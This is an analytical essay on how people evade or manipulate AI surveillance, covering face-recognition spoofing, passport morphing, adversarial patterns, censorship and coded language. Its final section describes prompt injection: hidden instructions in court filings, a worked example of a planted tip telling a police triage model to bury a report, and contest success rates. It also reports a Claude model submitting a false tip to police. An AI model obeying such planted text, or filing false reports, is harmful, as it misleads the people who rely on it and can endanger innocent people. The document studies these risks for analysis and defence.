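An impostor who doesn't resemble the holder can show the camera a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Vendors counter this with a liveness check, software that tries to tell a living face from an imitation. An active check requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn the head, while a passive check examines images the camera has already taken. In a later round of the Homeland Security trials, testers attacked six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the passive systems kept successful attacks within the department's limit. That system, also from Paravision, let through 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. Three of the six active systems stayed within the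 limit. One stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users, and another, from Idemia Public Security, took users an average of 23 seconds.

These results are recent and come from a government laboratory testing commercial products, so they are better evidence than most academic attacks. But they describe an applicant alone at home with a phone, with nobody watching. At an airport, a person wearing a mask of another man's face would have to walk past staff and other passengers to reach the gate.

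Liveness checks also reject honest people. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers on three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive checks. They measured only wrongful rejections and attempted no spoofs. Vendors had set their systems to reject 1 percent of genuine users, and the test allowed up to 3 percent on the worst phone. Seven of the nine systems met that limit in office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer. Four met it when an app took the picture automatically, and one met it in near darkness. The system that deteriorated most rejected nobody in office light but 66 percent of users of one phone in the dark.

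Border gates have their own lighting, so darkness is less of a problem there than on a doorstep or at a roadside check. But if a liveness check rejects many honest people, its operator will be tempted to relax it or let staff override it, and either makes spoofing easier.

An attacker can also bypass the camera by feeding prepared video into the system behind it. Checks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the texture of a rubber mask may miss this attack. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, used AI-generated images and free software to open a real bank account in the name of a person who did not exist, according to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site. He then closed the account and told the bank, which blocked the method.

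When a bank checks new customers' identities through their phones, the customers supply the camera. At a border gate, the state's camera sits inside a cabinet, so feeding it false video requires tampering with the hardware or breaking into the network, which is a system takeover. Attacks on phone-based checks will matter more to enforcement as states move identity checks out of staffed offices. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security extended its identity-check trials to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

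### One passport for two travellers

In a morphing attack, software blends the faces of two people into one photograph that resembles both. One of them, who has a clean record, applies for a passport with that photograph, and the other uses the passport to travel. The passport is genuine, so it passes every check on its paper, chip and signature.

A second invented example, with lists of only two numbers, shows why the blended picture also passes the match. The applicant's list is (1, 0) and the smuggler's is (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.60, so the smuggler could not use the applicant's ordinary passport at any threshold in the table above. If the blended picture produces a list halfway between them, (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling, its similarity to each man is 0.89. That is slightly higher than the score of the honest traveller with the old photo, so a threshold strict enough to stop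 the smuggler would also stop the honest traveller.

Face recognition's miss rates on ordinary photos have fallen markedly over seven years, but the leading algorithms' vulnerability to morphs, which blend two people's faces into one picture, has improved little if at all. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports these findings from figures that Mei Ngan presented in 2026. Ngan works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public tests of face recognition. NIST's *FATE MORPH* counts a morph as successful only if both people match it at a threshold that wrongly matches just one pair of strangers in 10,000. A likely reason for the lack of progress is that a useful matcher has to tolerate ageing, glasses and poor light, and morphs exploit that tolerance. Ngan hopes that if developers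 teach systems to tell twins apart, the morph problem may disappear too.

Until then, agencies can run separate software that looks for morphs. Some detectors examine only the suspect photo for traces of blending. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that such detectors generally missed more than 88 percent of morphs when set to wrongly flag one genuine photo in a hundred. By August 2025, NIST had reported that the best of them detected as many as 100 percent of morphs at the same false alarm rate, if their developers had trained them on pictures from the same morphing software. Detection could fall well below 40 percent on pictures from unfamiliar software. Other detectors compare the suspect photo with a known genuine photo, such as the picture a gate takes of the traveller. The best of these detected 72 to 90 percent of morphs, whichever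 software had made them.

Morphs are presumably rare, so even a detector that catches 72 percent of them could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an airport's gates handle 50,000 travellers a day, five of them on morphed passports, and the detector flags one honest traveller in a hundred. It would catch three or four of the five and send about 500 innocent people to secondary inspection, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. Somebody has to examine every alarm, and how well officers spot a morph is a separate question. Ngan suggests running the detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. That would measure the problem, but anyone who used a morphed passport would already be in the country.

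Adding a morph detector can weaken the gate in another way. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide for passport and border agencies, consider a busy airport where the matcher and the detector together reject too many honest travellers. The agency might compensate by making the matcher less strict, which lets in more ordinary look-alikes. Or it might skip the morph check for passports from countries that take applicants' photos under supervision.

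Taking the photo under supervision is also Ngan and Grother's strongest recommendation. An applicant photographed by an official cannot submit a blended picture. Where supervision is impractical, a sealed photo booth can send the image directly to the agency, but the booth then needs its own liveness check. Checking a second body measurement also helps. Some passports store fingerprints or iris images, which agencies often collect in person, and Ngan mentions Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of checking more than one trait. These defences work, but they shift the weak point to the passport office, where the attendant supervising the photo can be bribed.

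Nobody knows how many people have crossed borders on morphed passports. Ngan and Grother write that authorities detected the known cases through ordinary border and immigration work. They cite a 2018 report in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that activists had got a photomontage into a passport. The activists showed that a passport office would accept such a picture, which is the harder half of the scheme. Ngan and Grother also cite a 2022 conference talk about cases in Slovenia, which are closer to what a ruler would worry about. Agencies have only recently had software that can find morphs, so successful travellers would have left no trace, and the small number of known cases is a poor guide to the real total.

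### Avoiding a match in the street

Evasion can help a person in the street, who walks on if the camera finds no match, but not at a border gate, which stays shut without one. The simplest method is to cover the face. Researchers have put more effort into adversarial patterns, which are designs computed to push the feature vector away from the wearer's true one while leaving the face visible.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for face-paint patterns that would work on any face. A demonstrator cannot know which model the police use, so they computed patterns against some models and kept those that also worked against others. They then painted one random and two optimised patterns on 20 volunteers, and photographed the volunteers with and without paint. The 1,120 photos covered five poses and two distances, in good and consistent light. The table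 gives the average accuracy of ten models in recognising that two photos show the same person.

| Paint | Accuracy on real faces |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Optimised pattern, restricted colours | 82.8% |
| Optimised pattern, any colours | 80.2% |

In a computer simulation, the most effective of these patterns had reduced accuracy to 26 percent. Most of the effect was therefore lost when the patterns were applied to skin, and studies that test such attacks only on digital images probably overstate their effect by a wide margin. Accuracy also varied widely between models. One version of FaceNet, an older model, recognised only 49 percent of the pairs, while three models built on transformers, a newer design, all stayed above 90 percent. A police force that updated its software would therefore remove much of the patterns' remaining effect.

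Even the 20 percent failure rate overstates how well the paint would work in the street, because a street camera takes many pictures of each passer-by and the police need only one match. If each picture independently had a 20 percent chance of failing, a person would escape recognition in all of five pictures about once in 3,000 walks. The true odds are better than that, because pictures taken a second apart are far from independent, but the wearer still has to avoid recognition in every picture. Street lighting favours the wearer, since it is worse than the light the volunteers stood in. Several volunteers also could not unlock their own phones while painted, which suggests that systems with strict thresholds are easier to evade. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect the paint to do better against searches of very large databases for a similar reason. They also concede that covering the face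 would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* reports a much higher success rate for attacks on face recognition in near-infrared light. Cameras use this light, which people can't see, to work in darkness. Some engineers had expected such systems to be harder to fool because the images vary less. Three people in a dark room wore glasses with printed frames computed to fool the models, and Cohen and Sharif took ten pictures for each attack on six models. The wearers avoided recognition in 98 percent of the pictures and passed as a randomly chosen other person in 78 percent. Against the one model trained to resist such attacks, impersonation fell to 37 percent, but evasion still worked 97 percent of the time.

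The two studies differ so much mainly because of what the attacker knew. Cohen and Sharif computed each pair of glasses for one wearer, with full access to the model they were attacking. The glasses evaded a closely related model in 23 to 63 percent of pictures, but usually evaded a model of a different design in fewer than 14 percent. A police force that buys a widely used open model has less protection than one with a private system, because an attacker can practise on a copy. The test of three people in one room used a small sample, and its result mostly shows that infrared light alone is no defence.

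In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 papers published between 2016 and 2024 and reached a similar view of the difficulty. An attack has to survive printing, changing light and movement, look natural enough not to attract attention, and carry over to a model whose inner workings are secret. They cite 26 papers for physical tests in controlled laboratories and only four for tests of complete systems in uncontrolled conditions, and the complete systems they name are phones and consumer apps. Fooling a phone shows that an attack can work on a product in service, but not that the same attack would defeat a police camera at twenty metres.

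Companies already sell clothing with such patterns, but the security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that it works. In an August blog post, *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2026), he calls it "mostly security theater" because nobody has tested it seriously, and adds that an update to the recognition software could undo any effect it has. The measurements on painted faces support his point about updates. They also suggest that the clothing could endanger buyers by leading them to take risks in front of cameras that they would otherwise avoid.

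Another approach is to tamper with the pictures that a system compares faces against. DiffProtect, a prototype from a project funded by the US military research agency DARPA, makes small changes to a photo before its owner posts it online, so that people still recognise the face but software does not. The Debrief's *New DARPA-Funded AI Tool Can Defeat Modern Facial Recognition Systems* reports that it worked against two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. This could hinder a police force that gathers faces from social media, but it gives little protection against a state that photographs every citizen for an identity card.

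According to WeLiveSecurity, Moore had himself added to a face recognition watchlist at a busy London railway station, then walked through the monitored area while software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's in the camera feed. The system, which British police also use, never flagged him. Any matcher would have failed in the same way, because it would not have received a picture of Moore's face. A fugitive would first need to be able to alter the station's video, and someone who could do that could also blank the screen or delete the recording. The account comes from a company that sells security products and was published to promote a conference talk. It is a good argument for protecting the link between camera and computer, but it does not show whether a person can fool the camera by appearance alone.

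### Which attacks need skill

Covering the face takes no skill or computation and does not depend on which model the police use. Protesters in Hong Kong did it with masks and umbrellas. However, a lone masked man in a barefaced crowd draws the attention of any officer nearby, though he does not stand out in a cold winter, an epidemic or a large demonstration.

Painting on an adversarial pattern is also easy, and took the helpers in Luxembourg five to ten minutes per face. But designing one takes expertise in machine learning, and the wearer cannot tell whether it works. Unlike a phone, which immediately shows that it has failed to recognise its owner, a watchlist camera gives no sign either way, so a fugitive learns that the pattern has failed only when the police arrive. Researchers see the result of every attempt, which is much of the reason they get better results than a fugitive could.

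Morphing, by contrast, uses free or cheap software and, as Ngan and Grother note, requires no great technical expertise. The hard part is finding an accomplice who looks similar, is entitled to a useful passport and will risk prosecution to apply for it. Smuggling networks already face this kind of recruitment problem when they look for drivers or corrupt officials. The traveller also doesn't need to know anything about the particular gate, because he relies on a tolerance that all the leading matchers share. Of all the attacks on face recognition, morphing best supports the premise that a ruler's opponents can manipulate systems in practice. But it helps someone who wants to cross a border unnoticed, and a crowd trying to bring down a government would gain more from covering their faces with scarves.

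## How do people evade automated monitoring of crowds, behaviour and speech?

Police who use software to predict who will cause trouble from people's movements, contacts or messages are relying on guesses, whereas a border gate can check a traveller's identity against a passport. The people being watched can also change what they do, and most ways of doing so need no skill. They can leave a phone at home, replace a banned word with a pun or meet friends in a kitchen. Dissidents took similar precautions against human informers long before such software existed.

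### A few opponents among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the central difficulty the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Predictive software gives each person, act or message a risk score, and officials must choose the score at which the state will act. If they set the threshold low, the police go after many innocent people, who then have a grievance against the state, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents.

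Active dissidents, like morphed passports, are rare, so even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a scan of a million people, ten of whom are real threats, by a system that is 99 percent accurate. If that accuracy holds for both groups, the system flags 99 percent of the threats and 1 percent of everyone else:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

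Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The authorities can either ignore the alarms and waste their money, or pursue them all and anger thousands of innocent people.

Opponents can make this ratio worse in two ways. Some can evade the system by behaving so ordinarily that it flags them no more often than anyone else. Others can recruit decoys who set off the alarm on purpose, perhaps by posting a banned slogan or loitering outside a ministry. The table adds a case where five of the ten threats evade the system, and one where 10,000 sympathisers act as decoys and the system flags them as often as it flags real threats.

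| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms per real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion, no decoys | 10 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Five threats evade | 5 | 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| 10,000 decoys | 10 | 19,800 | about 2,000 |
| Both | 5 | 19,800 | about 4,000 |

If the police can check 1,000 alarms at random, they can expect to find one real threat in the first case and will probably find none in the last. Five careful people reduce the share of alarms that are real threats as much as 10,000 decoys do. Decoys are therefore hard to use in the street, where each of them risks arrest, but easy to use online, where one person can run thousands of fake accounts. The police may not regard a human decoy as a false alarm, since someone who risks arrest to waste their time is a kind of opponent. If they raise the alarm threshold to reduce their workload, they miss more of the real threats.

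The harm from a false alarm depends on what the state does next. Ten thousand wrongful arrests could start a riot, while wrongly deleting ten thousand messages would mostly irritate people. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the Stanford scholar Jennifer Pan tells Truex in an interview that she asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket times. Censors can tolerate many more false alarms like this than police can, so the dilemma is milder for them.

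Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive dates and loosening it abruptly after a backlash. They cite China's strict covid controls, which the government relaxed on 7 December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities. The example fits only loosely, because the controls were also straining the economy and a lockdown confines everyone in a district regardless of their risk scores.

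### What repression does to the training data

Repression also spoils the data that monitoring software learns from, according to *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* by Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University. A censorship model learns from past posts that censors either removed or left up. In a repressive country people stop writing the riskiest posts, so the model has few examples of what it most needs to recognise. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

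Suppose that nobody dares to call for the president to resign. The model learns that posts containing the word "resign" are about somebody's job. When a crisis comes and thousands of people use the word about the president, the model lets their posts through. Frightened citizens have unintentionally created a blind spot similar to one caused by data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples on purpose. Propaganda adds to the distortion. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes how governments fund automated accounts and paid commenters to imitate ordinary users, and how programmers struggle to tell them apart from real ones.

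Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, a post on the writer Cory Doctorow's blog, explains how Yang tested the idea.

1. He collected 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the covid pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts on the subject. These stood in for what people write when they feel free to write it.
2. He obtained the censorship model of a real Chinese social media company and used it to work out which of the posts it would block.
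3. He varied how far people hid or falsified their views, and measured how much worse AI performed when it learned from the distorted posts.
4. He simulated a crisis in which people stopped holding back.
5. He added posts that Chinese users had written on Twitter, where Chinese censors could not delete them.

The censorship model's accuracy fell as repression increased, and it was lowest in the simulated crisis, when a ruler would need censorship most. Farrell (2023) points out in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that training the model on more posts of the same censored kind made almost no difference. Adding the Twitter posts helped considerably, but Pluralistic reports that the improved model was still far less accurate than one trained on a full set of honest posts.

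The experiment is better evidence than the argument because it used real posts and software from a working company. But the self-censorship was simulated, and even the early pandemic posts came from people who had lived with censorship for years. The company's model also decided which posts counted as sensitive, so its mistakes affect the results.

The blind spot might not last long, because a crisis supplies the missing examples and censors can retrain their software on them. A few days' delay could still matter. Ceaușescu lost power five days after the shootings in Timișoara. A human censor would need no retraining to understand the first call he read for the president to resign.

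### How censors keep up with coded language

Chinese platforms first relied on human reviewers and turned to AI when there was too much for the reviewers to read. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay by a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, examines how censors might make up for the missing data. They could use posts from foreign platforms such as X, as in the experiment with Twitter posts. Law thinks this helps only partly, because political talk on foreign platforms differs from the puns and allusions people use on Weibo and WeChat. Hiring foreign workers to write or label examples has the same problem, since they rarely know the slang.

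Chinese censors therefore still depend on people. AI scans everything and removes or flags what looks sensitive, then human reviewers make the final judgment on ambiguous cases. Law also cites a report by the research group InterSecLab on leaked documents about surveillance systems that China exports. In those systems, software flags suspicious users or traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity as they go.

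Law advises Chinese citizens to write plainly on foreign platforms, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded language there. The advice may backfire, because domestic data lacks plain statements of dissent, and uncensored foreign posts improved the model in the Twitter experiment.

Once officials know which topic to suppress, they can use a method as simple as blocking a phrase. This works even in private chats, but only until people find another phrase. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and very long lives. Law recounts that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, which disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. The same thing happened when a second user tried the phrase.

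Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet blocks, summarises research from the early 2010s by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, which found that clever phrasing could beat keyword filters but not human censors. A single content provider might employ up to 1,000 of these censors. If software still could not recognise puns, wordplay would be a strong reason to keep them.

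That reason is getting weaker. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts that two people had labelled by hand. The models had to decide whether each post contained coded language, such as three emojis that together stand for a banned term. They were right about 79 to 82 percent of the time with a basic prompt, and 83 to 84 percent when the prompt also explained how people disguise meanings. Two older methods that learned from labelled examples scored 68 percent. Software that always answered "no" would have scored 55 percent, because that share of the posts contained no coded language.

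Those figures probably overstate how well the models would work as censors. Coded language appeared in almost half the posts, partly because Firoozfar and colleagues looked for it. It would be rarer in an ordinary feed, so more of the alarms would be false. A censor adding new codewords to a blocklist also needs to know the expressions themselves, not just which posts contain them. Even with the better prompt, the models located only 59 to 66 percent of the expressions.

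Cheaper models have more trouble with Chinese wordplay. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), named after a disguised phrase used in online reviews, tested models on ambiguous homophones, where a writer substitutes words that sound like the intended ones. GPT-5-mini correctly identified 61 percent of cases, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, identified 23 percent. A platform that checks billions of messages has a financial reason to use a small model, so evasion may keep working for some time after the best models can detect it.

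Still, disguising a message with a pun may not protect its author from monitoring. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and tested how disguised keywords affected it. The system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors. Its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which helps the authorities in other ways. Someone whose posts all get through could therefore still end up on a list of people to watch.

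Human reviewers have limits too. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, second-line reviewers, who monitor the work of frontline censors, checked around 50,000 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is just over half a second per item, hardly enough time to decode an unfamiliar pun. In Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, expects language models to make the work much more efficient and fine-grained. Pan is less sure, and told Truex that the same models also produce far more text for censors to sort.

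### Hiding, or letting the cameras look

In the street, evading surveillance is easily confused with defying it, because both can look like a failure of surveillance. Protesters in Hong Kong tried to evade it with masks, umbrellas and laser pointers, though Anastasopoulos and Lian give no measure of how often this worked. The government banned masks at protests in October 2019, which suggests that masks hindered surveillance. But a mask hides a face from a police officer as well as from a camera, so its success would be no reason to prefer officers to cameras. Lasers are different, because a dazzled camera records nothing while an officer standing beside it can still see who is holding the pointer.

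In Russia, some activists wore "dazzle" make-up to confuse face recognition, but later tests of face paint suggest it would have had little effect on modern software. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who did not try to hide, after he demonstrated alone in 2019. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that such systems do this kind of task well. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Glukhin's favour, holding that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates privacy, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court.

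The Chinese protesters who held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022 evaded text filters, since a blank sheet contains no forbidden words. Law takes the protests as evidence that the government reacts slowly to forms of dissent it has not seen before. But the protesters stood in public, often in front of cameras, where they could be recognised, and the authorities later detained or put pressure on some of them. Every police officer present also understood what the paper meant. The paper made suppression awkward because the police would have had to arrest people for holding nothing but paper, a problem they would have faced with or without AI.

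The clearest case of people accepting that they will be seen comes from Iran. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair and bodies. Women continued to appear in public without the required covering, and Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the technology was failing to stop civil disobedience even before the uprising of January 2026. They treat this as a visible limit of surveillance, although women who walked bareheaded past the cameras did not fool them and may well have been detected correctly.

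Enforcement failed after the detection stage. A camera can flag a woman and perhaps match her face to an identity record, but someone still has to fine her, seize her car or arrest her. If 100,000 women in a city go bareheaded, a perfect system produces 100,000 true alarms, and the police have to act on each of them. This is the reverse of the rare-threat problem, because there are too many offenders for the police to deal with. Iran's experience is therefore good evidence that detecting people does not by itself control them, though it is poor evidence that opponents can manipulate AI.

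Cameras did not keep the crowds of January 2026 off Iran's streets either, and the government had to rely on its armed forces. Machines that could punish as well as watch would reduce that reliance, which gives a ruler in Iran's position a reason to automate more. Protesters who accept being seen may also face consequences later, as they did in China, because the police can search recordings after the crowd has gone home.

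Mass defiance depends partly on what people believe about the monitoring system. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that many citizens censor themselves because they think AI sees everything, and that this "panopticon bluff" stops working once people see the AI fail. They cite research on algorithm aversion, which found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But the people in that research were choosing whether to take a machine's advice. A citizen who learns that police cameras make mistakes might become bolder, or might become more afraid of being wrongly arrested.

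Surveillance has not ended protest in China. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) that the public dissent recorded by the China Dissent Monitor has kept rising while digital control has deepened. Many of the protests are about unpaid wages, land seizures or pollution, and the participants have little reason to hide because they want officials to notice them. The rise may partly reflect better recording. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing other protests, and research linking face recognition to less unrest suggests the same.

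### Can better AI remove the dilemma?

Anastasopoulos and Lian answer no, for three reasons: real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials distort the data. They write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare threats, but this is true only if accuracy stays fixed. At 99.99 percent accuracy for both groups, the scan of a million people would produce about ten true alarms and only 100 false ones. Some threshold would still be necessary, but a police force could check 110 people in a week, and few rulers would worry about the rest.

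Combining signals can have the same effect. Suppose the police use one system that reads messages and another that tracks phones, each 99 percent accurate, and act only when both raise an alarm. If the systems' errors are independent, about ten true alarms remain and false alarms fall from 10,000 to 100. In practice, the errors are seldom independent. For example, a journalist who writes to dissidents also attends their meetings, and so triggers both systems.

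Requiring both alarms also makes evasion easier, because an opponent can avoid detection by leaving their phone at home. If five of the ten do this, the police get about five true alarms and 100 false ones, which is still a far better ratio than one system gave. The police could instead act on either alarm, so that an opponent had to evade both systems, but false alarms would then rise to about 20,000. Combining signals can therefore greatly improve the trade-off for the police, but they must still choose between missing more opponents and getting more false alarms.

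They can also narrow the search instead of scanning everybody. If they start with 1,000 associates of known activists, and five of the ten threats are among them, a 99 percent accurate system gives about five true alarms and ten false ones, but it misses the five threats who have no link to anyone on file. Detectives have always done this, and software that maps contacts makes it quicker.

The argument that people adapt to monitoring is stronger, because they can still change their behaviour as AI improves. But an organiser who makes herself hard to detect by never posting in public, carrying no phone and speaking only to trusted friends also finds it hard to gather a crowd. If fear of the software keeps the opposition that small, the ruler benefits even if the software identifies nobody.

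Officials' incentives are the hardest problem for engineers to fix. Local officials who must show their superiors a stable district may suppress alerts, while those under orders to be vigilant may inflate them. Officials can also use a system for their own ends, as some in Henan reportedly did with covid health codes. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that vendors overstate their products' reliability. The ruler still faces a principal-agent problem, because he now depends on whoever supplies the machine's data and tunes it. Roberts, a political scientist whom Truex interviewed alongside Pan, thinks machines might reduce the problem by gathering information without human intermediaries. That would help only where officials cannot alter the inputs or the alert threshold.

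All three reasons also apply to human watchers. Informers who wrongly denounce one neighbour in a hundred produce the same 10,000 false alarms in a city of a million, and may add more out of spite. People hide their opinions from informers as well as from software, and local police chiefs falsified reports long before monitoring was automated. Human watchers have some advantages, since they can ask questions, hear a tone of voice and understand a new joke. But Ceaușescu's officials could do all of this and still did not foresee that the crowd they had assembled would boo him.

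## Can language models and robots used in security work be turned against their operators?

People have to change how they behave to mislead software that scores behaviour. But a language model accepts instructions in ordinary sentences, so anyone who can add text to its input can try to instruct it. The risk to a ruler depends on what security agencies let these models read and what the models can do afterwards.

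### What security agencies use them for

The FBI, the main federal police agency in the United States, is one of the better-documented users. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), software at its national tip line transcribes each call, drafts a summary, searches for related complaints and gives every tip a "lead value" so that examiners see the most alarming ones first. Other tools translate text, audio and video. Patel, the agency's director, puts their accuracy at 80 percent and says linguists handle the rest. He was promoting his own record, so his account is better evidence of what the tools do than of his claim that they prevented school shootings.

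The FBI also has a system for searching video, which grew out of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when investigators had more footage than they could process. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities* reports that the system finds number plates, text and specific objects, and tracks a face across footage without identifying the person.

Language models appeal to enforcement agencies largely because the agencies receive so many tips. The FBI told The Washington Times (2024) that it received about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day. *Not Your Typical Government Tipline* (2026) found that at another enforcement agency, the US Environmental Protection Agency, a system built on a language model raised the accuracy of routing tips to the right division from 31.8 to 82.4 percent and filtered out three quarters of the irrelevant ones.

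Local police use language models to write reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, describes the most prominent product, Draft One from the body-camera maker Axon, which turns audio from an officer's camera into a first draft of the officer's report. These tools influence which tip an officer reads first and how a report describes a suspect, so people have a reason to manipulate them even though the tools don't make arrests.

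### Why evidence can act as an instruction

A language model receives the operator's instructions, for example to summarise a tip and rate its urgency, in the same run of text as the tip itself, usually just before it. A well-built database keeps commands and data separate, but a language model processes both in the same calculation, and only training teaches it to give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's. That training usually works, but it isn't guaranteed to. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model, according to SuperAlign's commentary.

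*AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an accidental case in Heber City, Utah, in which background audio corrupted a police report. Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television during a call, and Draft One, the AI tool that drafted the report from the body camera recording, wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. Nobody would have believed that draft. SmarterArticles is more concerned about plausible errors, such as a report that a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached toward it. An attacker would try to cause errors of this kind.

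People have already tried to manipulate AI deliberately through court filings. *AI“隐形欺诈”挑战司法程序* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on "invisible fraud", describes a lawyer in northern Brazil who added instructions to a filing in white type on a white background. They were meant for Galileo, the AI system that organises the court's documents and drafts its rulings. Galileo flagged the hidden text and the judge penalised the lawyer. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports a similar attempt, in which a filing contained instructions for any AI model reading it to take the writer's side. Odd white spaces exposed that attempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Both people needed only a word processor, so ordinary citizens can clearly attempt this attack. Both attempts failed, but successful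 ones are less likely to reach the news.

### One tip on its way to an analyst

Suppose an arms dealer fears that a former partner is about to report him. He has read that the intelligence service uses a language model to sort tips, so he sends in his own tip first.

1. He fills in the public web form with a dull story about a neighbour's van. In the middle he adds a passage meant for the software, which tells it that reports naming him come from a known hoaxer and deserve the lowest priority.
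2. The next day the partner reports him truthfully. The system searches for related tips, finds the dealer's because it contains the same name, and gives the model both, along with the service's instructions.
3. The model should treat the dealer's passage as something a stranger wrote. If it follows the passage as an instruction, it rates the partner's report 10 out of 100 when it would otherwise have given it 85.
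4. Analysts start with the highest ratings. The partner's report now lies beneath thousands of others, with a summary that calls it a probable hoax.

The dealer can't see the ratings, so he never learns whether the passage worked and can't improve it. The service can have the model rate each tip separately, so that his passage can't affect the rating of the partner's report. It can also run a separate program that looks for text resembling instructions, or set a fixed rule that any tip mentioning weapons gets at least 60. If the model can't delete or close a tip, the most he can achieve is a delay. A failed attempt would also draw suspicion to him, because the passage contains his name and shows that he has something to hide.

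The harm a successful injection can do depends largely on whether software or a person sees the tip first. In 2024 an FBI official told a conference that staff looked at tips first and software then checked for anything they had missed, The Washington Times reported. Under that arrangement, an injection would have affected only the second check. An attacker has more to gain when software ranks tips for the examiners, as Patel describes. The FBI has also said that a person assesses every tip, according to FedScoop. If so, someone would still see the dealer's report eventually.

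Someone who cannot fool the model could try to overload it with false reports. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false tip about a murder through a form on a police website. A spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it. A filter might be less effective against thousands of tips that a model had written to look different.

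### How often prompt injection works

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, a model read email, edited software or operated a computer on someone's behalf. To win, an attacker usually had to make the model take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, text in a fake marketing email led the model to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, which is close to what the arms dealer wants.

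About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas. But unlike the dealer, they could read the conversation that came before their text, knew exactly which action to trigger, and saw the model's response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for single-step attacks.

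Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has collected the attacks that transfer best between models into a standard test. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published results on about 1,800 of these attacks. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

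| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

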